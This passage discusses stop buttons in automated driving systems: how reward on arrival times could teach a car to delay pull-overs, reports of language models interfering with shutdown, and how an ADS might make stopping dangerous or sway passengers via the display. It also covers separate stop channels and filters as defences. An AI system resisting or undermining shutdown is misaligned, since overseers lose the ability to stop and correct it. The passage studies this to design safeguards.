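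A car can learn to avoid stops only if its training penalises them, directly or through delays, and its behaviour affects whether or how soon they happen. A pull-over request could meet both conditions. Suppose a company scores its ADS on arrival times, and each request causes a delay. Over several updates, the ADS might become more selective about stopping places and take 40 seconds to pull over instead of 15. Some passengers would cancel the request before the car stopped. No engineer would have intended this, and each choice of stopping place might look reasonable by itself. The company could detect the change by comparing the time from request to standstill, and the share of requests cancelled, before and after each update.

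A stop can also cause problems after it ends, because some learned controllers keep an internal memory of recent events that may be out of date when they regain control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) compares matched simulated drone flights with and without interruptions, to separate the effects of a degraded memory from those of the drone's changed position. A car that has stood still for ten minutes may similarly need to observe the traffic again before it moves.

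Some experiments have found language models interfering with attempts to shut them down, but *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome. An ADS that can only steer, brake and accelerate has far fewer ways to interfere. It cannot cut the wires of a stop button or rewrite the software of a separate safety controller if its designers give it no access to them.

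A stop channel that bypasses the ADS therefore removes most of the problem, whatever the ADS has learned. A separate check can also monitor the learned software continuously. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learned planner that drove on the Las Vegas Strip with and without a safety filter. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice for undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test required it. Two takeovers are too few to show that the filter made the difference.

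A separate channel does not prevent Adam's problem, because the ADS still controls the car until someone presses the button. It can make a working stop dangerous to use by choosing a lane with no shoulder or leaving too little room for the car behind. The ADS may also control the cabin display, which influences whether a passenger sees any reason to stop. Designers can limit these effects with fixed rules on following distance and warnings from separate sensors.

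Companies also need to take care in how they use stops as training data. Penalising every stop rewards the software for avoiding stops, but ignoring them all loses evidence of bad driving. A company could instead have people review why each stop happened. If the car was heading for a cyclist, the company would penalise the driving that led to the stop but not the stop itself. If a passenger felt ill, neither the driving nor the stop would affect the software's score.
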